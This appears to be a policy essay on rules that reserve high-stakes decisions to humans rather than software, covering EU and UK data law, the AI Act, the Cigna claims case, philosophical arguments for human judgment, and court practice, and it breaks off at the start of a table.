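The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

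The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that had referred the case said a low score almost always led the bank to refuse. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, the woman could have asked only the bank to explain the score, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

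In the AI-first arrangement, having a human read the score and sign the refusal may therefore not be enough to keep the decision outside Article 22 if people with low scores are nearly always refused. The ruling concerned credit, so whether it applies to hospital risk scores is still debated. If it does, a company that sells sepsis scores could be making automated decisions about patients it has no contact with.

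If a score is right 99 times in 100, competent doctors should nearly always follow it, yet their rate of agreement would look like the bank's. To decide whether a doctor's decision "draws strongly" on the score, a court would therefore have to ask whether the doctor had other evidence and would have acted on it, as well as how often the doctor agreed with the score. The SCHUFA judgment gives little guidance on this.

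In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two years longer. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

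A human reviewer needs much the same explanation as the customer does. A doctor who knows that a patient's score would drop sharply without one blood test can repeat that test. But Article 22 doesn't give reviewers a right to explanations, so their employer has to get them from the supplier.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 is still in force as adopted, but the EU is considering a November 2025 proposal from the European Commission to reword it as a list of cases in which organisations may use fully automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

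The member states' governments seem to have agreed. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text did not include the weaker version. The second compromise text keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's April 2026 working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*.

But the second text would make the contract exception easier to use. An explanatory passage clarifies that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then automate loan decisions without showing that its staff couldn't make them. The change would matter much less to courts and hospitals, since a defendant has no contract with the court and a contract alone can't justify automated decisions based on health data.

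The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The reform was still a proposal on 17 November, when Turki (2026) described its likely effects on workers in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

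### The British test

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, software may make most significant decisions alone. The organisation must inform the person and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. An arrangement in which a human reviews the decision only on appeal is therefore lawful for ordinary personal data. The Act still prohibits software from making significant decisions alone using health data, unless the person gives explicit consent, or there is a substantial public interest and either a contract or a law requires or authorises the decision.

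A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so a human who hears a complaint afterwards doesn't count. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A minister can also declare, with Parliament's approval, whether a particular kind of case includes meaningful involvement. A future government could use this power to require real review, or to declare that a single click counts as meaningful involvement.

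The regulator, the ICO, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) in draft on 31 March, and it will feed into a statutory code of practice. Organisations probably need the help, since in May the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cited evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that reviews be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

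The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are fully automated only if nobody has "an opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence" them. A veto passes this test even if nobody ever uses it. Whether a veto counts as human involvement under British law therefore depends on who is deciding.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The GDPR and the British Act regulate decisions, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly regulates how developers build high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,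 training and authority.

The two articles cover authority, competence and much of the information a reviewer needs, but neither requires the employer to allow a minimum amount of time for each case. Article 14 also doesn't generally require a human to make the decision. A hospital could comply by using a veto arrangement, as long as the system has a working stop button and somebody competent is watching it.

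Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for the police and border authorities. Few other provisions of European law require people to confirm an individual result.

An amendment adopted on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, giving developers and users more time to prepare. The duties will apply to software for courts from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028.

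### Five hard cases

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected claims. Software checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If there was no match, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

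Cigna disputed this account. It described the software as simple sorting technology rather than AI, and pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. That lowers the stakes for patients, who face a bill instead of a missed treatment, but it doesn't affect whether the doctors decided. They had the authority to approve payment and presumably the competence to judge the claims, but not enough time or information to do so.

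Cigna formally used the AI-first arrangement, but in practice it was much closer to the appeal arrangement, since patients had to challenge a refusal to get a doctor to consider their case. According to the same report, Cigna expected only about 5 per cent to do so. If that estimate was right, about 95 per cent of these patients never got a doctor's judgment.

**The human-written protocol.** People wrote Cigna's list, so it also raises the question of whether writing a rule counts as deciding the cases it covers. Suppose a hospital's senior doctors agree that any patient whose potassium falls below a certain level should get a supplement, and software then orders it automatically. The doctors chose the rule and can explain and defend it. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft guidance would still not count this as human involvement, because people who design a system do their work before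 there is a case to influence.

Nobody complains that a human hasn't decided when a nurse follows a protocol, even one that allows no discretion. The nurse can still notice that the patient's kidneys are failing and call a doctor before giving a supplement that could kill him. Software can detect only what the protocol's writers thought to include. A protocol run by software therefore satisfies the second half of Guterres's rule, that humans must answer, much better than the first half, that they must decide. That may well be enough for a cheap and harmless treatment.

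An implanted defibrillator must fire before any doctor could approve the shock. But a cardiologist examined the patient, recommended the device and set the heart rhythms that trigger it, and the patient agreed. This is more plausibly a human decision than the potassium protocol is, because the cardiologist judged the individual patient, even though she did so months earlier. A rule could allow such decisions if a doctor has set limits for a named patient and waiting would be dangerous.

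Many of the defibrillators in railway stations analyse the heart rhythm and then tell a bystander to press a button to deliver the shock. The bystander takes the final step, but usually has no medical training and can't read the rhythm. The machine makes the decision, and the button mostly ensures that nobody is touching the patient. Few people would want to change this, which suggests that "humans must decide" is a poor rule for emergencies.

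Software that sorts referral letters to specialists affects how long each patient waits, and a long enough wait can do as much harm as a refusal. The closest parallel is software that screens CVs and ranks candidates, which Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls "a textbook example" of automated decision-making. But an employer may never look at a candidate whom the software has filtered out, whereas the specialist will eventually see the patient. Whether a place in the queue is a high-stakes decision therefore depends on how much harm the wait can do. A hospital could let software order patients within a safe waiting time, and require a doctor to read the letter of anyone who would wait longer. If the safe limit is two weeks for a suspected cancer and six months for a sore knee, most patients will never need that check.

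A **one-way rule** lets a machine grant a request but lets only a human refuse it. The British rules for law enforcement similarly restrict automated decisions only when they adversely affect the person. California has applied the idea to health insurance since 2025. AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a qualified health professional may make that judgment.

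A one-way rule saves a lot of work. If software can safely grant 85 per cent of a hospital's 60,000 requests a year, doctors have to review only 9,000. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take less than one full-time doctor, instead of about six for all 60,000. The rule also protects people from the error they usually fear most, a refusal by a machine.

Read literally, Guterres's rule doesn't allow this, because granting a request can be a high-stakes decision too. Sometimes that strictness is justified. Automatic approval of an opioid prescription can harm the patient, and automatic release of a violent defendant can harm his former partner. When resources are scarce, granting one request may also mean refusing another. If a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and software gives it to the first suitable patient, the second is in effect refused a bed without any human considering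 the case.

The doctor who reviews the remaining requests knows that the software did not approve them. She may treat that as evidence against the patient, even if the only problem was a missing code. Cigna's system had an extreme form of this weakness. The company said that its software paid most claims automatically, and a doctor had to sign every refusal, so the system already formally followed a one-way rule.

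## The arguments for a human final decision, and the objections

Cigna's doctors signed every refusal, and the patients gained almost nothing from it. The reasons for requiring a human final decision determine whether the rule is worth having and how much a human must do to satisfy it.

The obvious argument for a human final decision is that humans judge cases more accurately than machines, and people should get the more accurate judgment. But the claim about humans may already be false for some decisions, and software is improving. It therefore helps to test every argument on a case where the machine is clearly better.

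Suppose the best judge available to a court gets 200 of 1,000 bail decisions wrong, and the court's software gets 100 wrong. An error here means jailing someone who would have appeared for trial and harmed nobody, or releasing someone who flees or commits a crime. Suppose also that a hospital's best doctor misjudges 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain, and the hospital's software misjudges 50.

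These numbers are invented but not absurd. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that software could cut the share of repeat offenders among released defendants from 20 to 10 per cent. The estimate covers only one kind of error, and Huq notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by a particular person.

If the software really makes fewer mistakes than judges, accuracy is a reason to let it decide, and a defendant it wrongly jails can't object merely that it made a mistake. Huq adds that American courts assess accuracy across a whole system and accept some wrong results. Even though juries must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, some innocent people go to prison.

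An AI system's errors might fall mainly on one ethnic group, which Huq considers a serious problem. But he points out that human judges can make more errors and distribute them just as unfairly. Supporters of a human final decision therefore need a reason other than accuracy.

### Answerability

Guterres wants humans to answer for decisions as well as make them. The argument behind this has three premises and a conclusion:

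- When a decision seriously harms someone, somebody must be able to give reasons for it and take the blame if it was wrong.
- A machine can't take blame.
- If a machine made the decision, no human can fairly take the blame either.
- Therefore a human must make every decision that could seriously harm someone.

Hardly anyone disputes that machines can't take blame. In The Star's *AI can recommend; humans must decide*, Ng Kwan Hoong, a Malaysian professor of biomedical imaging, gives the example of an unconscious patient in intensive care. Software reports that the patient will almost certainly not recover and recommends withdrawing life support. The doctors find the analysis sound, but the software won't have to face the patient's family or live with the result.

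A more controversial claim is that no human can take the blame either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for this problem in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control and predict what it does. A system that learns can change in ways neither its maker nor its user could foresee, so he concluded that blaming them would be unfair. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. If one commits a war crime, he argued, the programmer didn't foresee it, the commander didn't choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, gives responsibility gaps as one reason AI should assist clinicians rather than replace them.

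The main objection is that institutions can be held responsible for the software's mistakes. The hospital could predict that the software would misjudge about 50 in every 1,000 patients, though not which ones. It chose to use the software anyway, and it can explain that choice, compensate those patients and withdraw the software if the number rises to 80. The law already makes employers pay for many mistakes by their staff, whether or not a manager was personally at fault.

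A grieving family may fairly object that compensation is not blame, and that a large hospital can treat it as a running cost. But a human decision often leaves them with no one to blame either. If a careful doctor misses a heart attack that most careful doctors would have missed, neither she nor anyone else is to blame.

Institutions have more difficulty giving reasons. Huq argues that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied earlier, when they chose the data and the goal. He also observes that officials often give no reasons. The US Supreme Court, for instance, usually gives no explanation when it refuses to hear an appeal. But the designers' reasons explain why missed court dates count against defendants in general, and a man whose only missed date was the day his daughter was born wants to know why it counted against him. Someone at the court must be able to tell him, and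 to correct the result if there is no good answer.

Even if responsibility gaps are real, adding a human may not close them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure that they could barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on the operators, and the crash of Air France flight 447, where much of it fell on the pilots.

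If a doctor has two minutes to review each AI recommendation and approves a wrong one, the hospital can point out that a qualified doctor made the decision. The family then has the wrong person to blame, and the managers who set the pace have less reason to change it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the supervising the policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed software look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability. Green would instead require agencies to justify the software publicly before using it and to show that any human oversight they rely on works.

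With the more accurate software, the hospital could give every patient a human decision-maker only by misjudging 50 more patients in every 1,000. It would be hard to explain to those additional patients that the hospital chose the less accurate method so that they would have a doctor to blame. The 50 in every 1,000 whom the software misjudges would still need an explanation and a remedy, but these wouldn't have to come from an individual decision-maker.

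### Dignity and reciprocity

Someone might accept that institutions can answer for a machine and still feel that a machine shouldn't send a person to prison. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be exposed to judgment. They conclude that a machine shouldn't judge people because it is never exposed to judgment itself.

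Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their model. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be the defendant, before another jury and under the same law, so her verdict is part of how citizens govern themselves. They jokingly suggest that a legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots are also defendants.

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) presents its argument as a reason to keep some human judgment even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense". Halving the machines' errors would not weaken the argument, because it does not rest on error rates.

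The premise that judges must be exposed to their own judgments is easier to attack, because reciprocity is really an argument about punishment. A judge who decides whether to deport a foreigner is often a citizen whom no court can deport. People may object to the deportation, but rarely on the ground that the judge could never face it. The premise is even less plausible in medicine, since a male obstetrician will never need a caesarean and nobody thinks this disqualifies him.

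In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that human judges should be subject to judgment themselves but denies that machines must be. He argues that the requirement serves other ends, which a machine might achieve differently. For example, if it matters because judges who could be punished themselves are less likely to be cruel, a legislature could get the same restraint from software by capping the sentences it can impose.

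So the disagreement is about whether reciprocity matters in itself. If it doesn't, the better machine should decide once the legislature has secured the other ends. Those who think it does have to say how many wrongful detentions they would accept to keep it. In the example, keeping the decision human means 100 extra errors in every 1,000 cases. A defendant who knows he is harmless would probably prefer the software. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that a defendant can't choose how a society punishes, just as he can't choose to have his enemies tried in secret.

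#### Being treated as an individual

A related argument is that defendants are entitled to be judged as individuals, but software treats them as members of a group. Huq replies that this depends on what the court is trying to find out. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it, so only her belief depends on the screen's colour at that moment. If the screen turns out to be red, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight.

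The difference matters when a court decides whether someone committed a crime. If courts convicted people because nine in ten people like them were guilty, a man with the wrong profile would face the same risk of prison whether or not he obeyed the law, so the law would no longer give him a reason to obey it. Bail, by contrast, concerns the future, which neither judge nor software can observe, so Huq sees no general objection to statistical evidence in bail decisions.

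He also points out that software can use evidence about the individual, and that human judges can rely on generalisations. So this argument supports a rule about evidence, which a court could apply to a machine as well as to a judge.

#### Huq's alternative

Huq doubts that human judgment is more dignified than a machine's. In a crowded court, a defendant may have a few minutes before a powerful stranger who airs his failings in public and perhaps dislikes him. Huq suggests that an impersonal machine may humiliate him less. He gives no evidence on how defendants feel, so his argument is only a reason not to assume that human judgment is more dignified.

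He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. A defendant could challenge software that was badly built, invaded their privacy or discriminated against their group, but couldn't insist on a human merely because software had made the decision. Courts and regulators would test how the software performs over many cases. With the better machine, this right would protect the defendants better than a human judge would, provided someone actually does the testing.

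Huq wrote only about decisions by the state, so he offers no view on whether a private hospital should let software treat patients. He also excluded ethical and other morally charged judgments, because he saw no prospect of machines making them well. His argument therefore applies much better to the prediction in a bail hearing than to deciding how severely a thief deserves to be punished.

### Discretion

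Rules written in advance don't fit every case. If only a person who looks at the case can notice that a rule doesn't fit and depart from it, a person must have the authority to do so.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on things that are easy to count, and that this changes the decision itself. A court's database may record that a man has moved house four times in a year, but not that he was fleeing a violent brother. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a right that addresses this concern. According to the article, whether a rule respects that right depends on how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is and how much harm an error would do.

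Huq discusses a real case from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check mistakenly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, when she applied for federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it.

The usual objection is that discretion produces inconsistency. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an experiment in which 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges were unanimous on whether to impose prison in only three of the cases. Discretion that allows one judge to be lenient may allow another to be harsh in a similar case.

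Huq finds a similar pattern in real sentencing. Until 2005, American federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm, turning the offence and the criminal record into a range of months. The Supreme Court then made the guidelines advisory. One study he cites found that the differences between judges doubled, and that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive six months more. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq concedes that whether a disparity is unjust depends on the purpose of punishment.

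The claim that only a person can notice an unusual case is also open to doubt. In "Chief Justice Robots" (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed testing a machine judge by its written opinions. Evaluators would compare them with human judges' opinions without knowing which were which. If the machine's opinions persuaded them at least as well, Volokh would accept it as a judge, regardless of how it produced them. Huq excluded moral judgments because he thought machines couldn't make them, and a machine that passed Volokh's test would weaken that reason.

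However, a persuasive opinion can leave out a crucial fact, and the evaluators see only what the opinion mentions. If the machine's opinion did not cover why the man had moved house four times, it might still read well. The test would be more convincing if the evaluators also read the full file and heard the witnesses.

#### The better machine and the unusual case

Software that makes half as many errors as a judge overall can still make more errors in some kinds of cases. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 defendants have unusual circumstances. The software gets 40 of these cases and 60 of the other 950 wrong, for a total of 100 errors. The judge gets 15 of the unusual cases and 185 of the others wrong, for a total of 200. If the court sends the unusual cases to the judge and leaves the rest to the software, it makes 75 errors, fewer than if either decided every case.

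Finding those 50 people is difficult. The software can't reliably pick them out, since it often fails because the relevant fact isn't in its data. The court could instead give defendants a right of appeal, but Huq objects that the wrong people may use it. He contrasts Catherine Taylor with an imaginary Elizabeth Taylor, whom the machine correctly refused and who tells the official a convincing lie. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge their children's deservedly low grades. If reviewers give in to appeals like these, the number of errors goes up.

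In this example, the judge errs in about 19 per cent of ordinary cases and the software in about 6 per cent, so each ordinary case that goes to the judge adds 0.13 errors on average. Sending the 50 unusual cases to the judge prevents 25 errors, but appeals from about 190 ordinary defendants would cancel that saving. Appeals therefore improve accuracy only if the court can screen them reasonably well, for instance by requiring the defendant to name a fact that the software lacked.

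Huq has two more objections to appeals. First, the law sometimes allows only a fixed list of facts, so a new fact can't change the result. If benefits depend only on income and age, a parent's illness is legally irrelevant. Second, if software regularly lacks some important fact, correcting the data helps everyone, whereas an appeal helps only those who complain. That is true, but Catherine Taylor needed housing before anyone corrected the database. Appeals can also reveal which facts are missing. Huq partly accepts this when he describes individual reviews as a possible tool for diagnosis.

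### Mercy

Mercy spares someone who deserves punishment. A judge who spares a young thief because a guideline overlooked his age is instead correcting a rule. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, describes mercy as undeserved by definition and impossible to explain fully by legal rules, which would make it much harder to automate than justice. He and Henderson call automated mercy impossible even in principle. They link mercy to reciprocity, since people find it easier to show mercy when they might need it themselves.

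A programmer could make software forgive one offender in 20 at random, but few people would call this mercy. A lower error rate would not prove that a machine is better than a judge in cases that may call for mercy. If any departure from the deserved punishment counts as an error, then every act of mercy is an error, and the machine might have a lower error rate because it never shows mercy.

Not everyone thinks losing mercy would be bad. *Mercy in Context* collects philosophers' and lawyers' opinions on both sides. Jeffrie Murphy condemned mercy as a vice and a product of "morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel thought it unfair to victims and other offenders. Its defenders include Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff. Huq argues that the value of mercy doesn't give defendants a right to a human judge, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

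This answers a defendant who claims to be owed mercy, but a legislature can still choose to allow for mercy even if no one is owed it. That doesn't require a human judge in every case. Huq mentions in a footnote that officials can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has decided, much as a president can pardon someone a court has already sentenced.

### Legitimacy

A court may jail someone only because the law gives judges that power, so a result from software has no authority until a judge adopts it. This correctly describes most legal systems, but a parliament could change the law to authorise the software, so anyone making this argument must also explain why it shouldn't.

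One possible reason to require human judges is that they slow the state down. A government that needs a judge for every detention can't easily detain 10,000 people in a night, but with software it might. Huq acknowledges that automation makes state power easier to use and that human decisions can slow its use. He also acknowledges that people leave room for the law to develop, because a programmer has to specify a goal that a statute can leave open. But he argues that other institutions could provide these benefits, and that giving each defendant a right to a human decision is an unreliable way to restrain a government. A legislature could instead limit how many people the software may detain before a court examines the whole operation.

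Greater accuracy doesn't weaken this argument much, because what matters is who sets the system's goal and who can stop it. Highly accurate software may be worse than inaccurate software in the hands of a bad government, since it makes fewer mistakes in identifying the government's opponents.

Delay is a better objection, because it also harms people whom the state should leave alone. Suppose each defendant waits five days for a judge, while the software takes a minute. If the judge would release 600 of the 1,000 defendants, those 600 spend a total of 3,000 days in jail waiting for her. The count of 200 errors includes none of those days. Optimists and critics of automation can both be right about the same software. Langford reports in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* that optimists expect automation to make legal services available to more people and decisions more predictable, while critics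 fear new forms of control and arbitrariness.

In healthcare, there may be no qualified person available to make the decision. Some scans already go unread for lack of a radiologist, and a rule that a radiologist must decide would keep software from reading them. Supporters of the rule can call for more judges and radiologists, but that doesn't help anyone who is waiting now. A one-way rule would shorten the queue, since software could release a defendant immediately and only detention would require a judge.

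### How fair people find machine judges

Another argument for human judges is that people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair, so machine judges may weaken obedience if people find them unfair. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler linking perceived fairness to legitimacy and compliance, but Huq notes that other researchers have challenged this evidence.

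Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments and found a "human-AI fairness gap", meaning that participants considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than proceedings before a machine. The gap shrank when the machine gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. Participants' beliefs about the judge's accuracy and thoroughness mattered more than whether the judge understood the litigant's perspective. This suggests that the gap would narrow further if people believed that the machine made half as many errors, though persuading them could be difficult.

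In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues tested whether adding a human to the process closes the gap. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants assessed decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who read the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Adding a human eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human reviewed the case only briefly rather than thoroughly. The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals.

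This is a problem for anyone who defends human decisions by appealing to public opinion. If people are equally satisfied with a careful judge and a hurried one, their satisfaction supports requiring a judge's signature but gives courts no reason to pay for a careful judge. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Patients might have been satisfied with Cigna's method if they had known only that a doctor made the decision.

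People don't always prefer a human decision-maker. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), participants chose whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute earnings. Over 60 per cent chose the algorithm, but participants then rated the human's decisions more favourably. These ratings depended mostly on their own gains and their ideas of a fair division. Dividing money in an online experiment has much lower stakes than a trial that could end in prison, so the result is weak evidence about trials. But it does suggest that the decision-maker people choose can differ from the one whose decisions they find fairer.

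### Consent to treatment

Courts impose decisions on people, whereas doctors normally need permission to treat them. According to the argument from consent, the patient must make the final decision, because the best treatment depends partly on what the patient cares about, and competent adults are entitled to decide that for themselves.

Surgery for early prostate cancer removes the tumour but may leave a man incontinent or impotent. Monitoring avoids these harms, at some risk that the cancer spreads. Software that predicts survival very well may recommend surgery, yet he may reasonably refuse. Even if the software has a better record than doctors, that record is irrelevant here, because it depends on what someone chose to count as an error. If the developer counted only deaths, the software can predict every patient's survival correctly and still recommend a treatment that many of them would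 regret. Bioethicists call this problem "computer paternalism".

The argument protects the patient's decision and gives the doctor no right to decide. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop* argues that rules requiring a human in medical decisions leave the human's role unclear and are usually written with a clinician in mind. Drawing on philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, the article proposes treating patients as "fellow workers" who help interpret the software's output instead of merely agreeing to the result. A patient might point out, for example, that his kidney value was abnormal only because he had run a marathon the day before.

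Patients may still need a human to talk to. Hirmiz lists compassion, recognition, communication, trust and respect for autonomy among a clinician's duties, and argues that AI has a limited capacity to fulfil them. That is a reason to keep clinicians talking to patients even if the software makes better diagnoses, but not necessarily a reason to require clinicians to approve the treatment.

The patient in intensive care can't make decisions. His values still matter, so someone has to find out what he would have wanted, usually from his family. Software could also estimate this from his past choices or from data about people like him. But if the estimate is wrong, he can't object, and his relatives may be the only people able to correct it.

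Consent can even count against a strict rule. A patient with chest pain may know that the software errs half as often as the doctor and ask to rely on it alone. He could waive a right to a human decision, but he couldn't waive a red line, even though he is the person it protects.

### What the arguments require

The better machine separates arguments that depend on human accuracy from arguments that don't:

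| Argument | If the machine halves the errors | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Falls, and favours the machine | Testing of the software |
| Perceived fairness | Mostly falls | At most a visible human |
| Answerability | Survives in part | An answerable institution |
| Legitimacy | Survives | An institution that controls the software's goals and can stop it |
| Discretion | Survives for unusual cases | A human appeal |
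| Mercy | Survives if mercy is valuable | A human with power to reduce the penalty afterwards |
| Reciprocity | Survives if it matters in itself | A human decision whenever the state punishes |
| Consent | Survives | A decision by the patient, or by someone who speaks for him |

Of the arguments in the table, only reciprocity and consent require a human decision in every case they cover. Reciprocity, which applies to guilt and punishment, is among the most disputed. Few people dispute the argument from consent, which applies to treatment, but it requires the patient to make the decision.

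A large group of decisions falls between these, including predicting whether a defendant will return for trial and reading a scan. For these decisions, the surviving arguments justify a weaker requirement than Guterres's. They support having an institution that is accountable for the software and an appeal to a person who can change the result in time. For example, a defendant jailed for two months because of the software's decision would get little help from an appeal that takes three months.

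All this assumes that the court and the hospital know the machine makes half as many errors. If they don't, the human may still be more accurate, and requiring a human decision is a reasonable precaution. But this precaution should end once there is good evidence, so it can't justify a red line.

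## Courts: what is reserved to judges

Several legal systems already reserve decisions in court to human judges, regardless of whether the judge or the software makes fewer errors. They differ in which decisions they reserve and how much the judge must do. These differences matter because a single case involves many decisions.

### The decisions in a case

When the police arrest a man for burglary, the court must assign his case to a judge, set dates, decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail, establish what happened, decide which offence it amounts to, choose a sentence and write down the reasons. Software now helps with each of these steps somewhere in the world. *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"* (Galgani, 2026), an analysis of Italy's new AI law, cites a Council of Europe advisory board that counted 125 tools in the courts of member states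 in 2023 and 2024, not all of which used AI.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of court software that is or isn't high-risk under the AI Act. It classifies a program that assigns cases by judges' workload, speciality and holidays as administrative. The classification could change if the program also assessed whether the court has jurisdiction, or whether one judge or a panel should hear the case.

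New Jersey and many other American jurisdictions use a statistical score called the Public Safety Assessment in bail decisions. It combines nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record into two ratings from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of committing a new offence. A judge sees the ratings and makes the final decision.

Software affects fact-finding mostly through the way it processes documents. Courts use speech recognition to transcribe hearings. The Commission doesn't consider this high-risk, though it accepts that errors may affect people's rights. If the software drops the "not" from "I did not see him", the judge may get a fact wrong even though no machine has interpreted anything. An appeal court in Stuttgart has used a program called OLGA to sort thousands of similar diesel emissions lawsuits by their facts. In the Commission's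 view, sorting alone can count as preparation, but a system that also finds similar rulings and suggests passages for the judgment is high-risk as a whole.

The Commission draws a similar distinction for legal research. It treats a keyword search tool as an ordinary search engine, but it considers software that picks precedents to fit the facts of a case to be helping with the judge's core task. Some software goes further and recommends sentences. In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using such a program for certain drug offences and rape, though judges may reject its recommendations.

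Language models have had the most effect on the writing of reasons. China Daily (2025) describes a system in Shenzhen's courts that covers filing, document review, hearings and drafting, and that cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. This saves only clerical work if the judge has already made up her mind. But judges sometimes discover while writing that they can't justify the result they intended, and American judges say that such an opinion "won't write". A language model can write a fluent justification for either side, so a judge who leaves the drafting to it loses this check.

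The Commission's examples partly reflect the difference. Software that drafts the reasoning is high-risk, but software that checks the judge's own finished draft against the file and lists facts she hasn't addressed is exempt, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. The exempt use is close to the human-first arrangement.

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, doubts that anyone can enforce a boundary between AI tools that only assist judges and tools that can interfere in decisions. Her 2025 report, quoted by Galgani, says it is "extremely difficult to draw a line" between the two.

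### How legal systems word the rule

Italy put the rule that reserves decisions to judges into a statute, Article 15 of Law 132/2025. Brazil's CNJ, the national council that oversees the courts, set it out in *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court derived it from the right to due process.

Other versions of the rule have less legal force. The European Union's *Recital 61* (2024) is part of the preamble to the AI Act. China's version, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is a policy document for all Chinese courts. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts are not binding, and the judiciary of England and Wales has guidance for its judges, which it revised in October 2025.

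| Text | Reserved to the judge | Open to AI | If someone breaks the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
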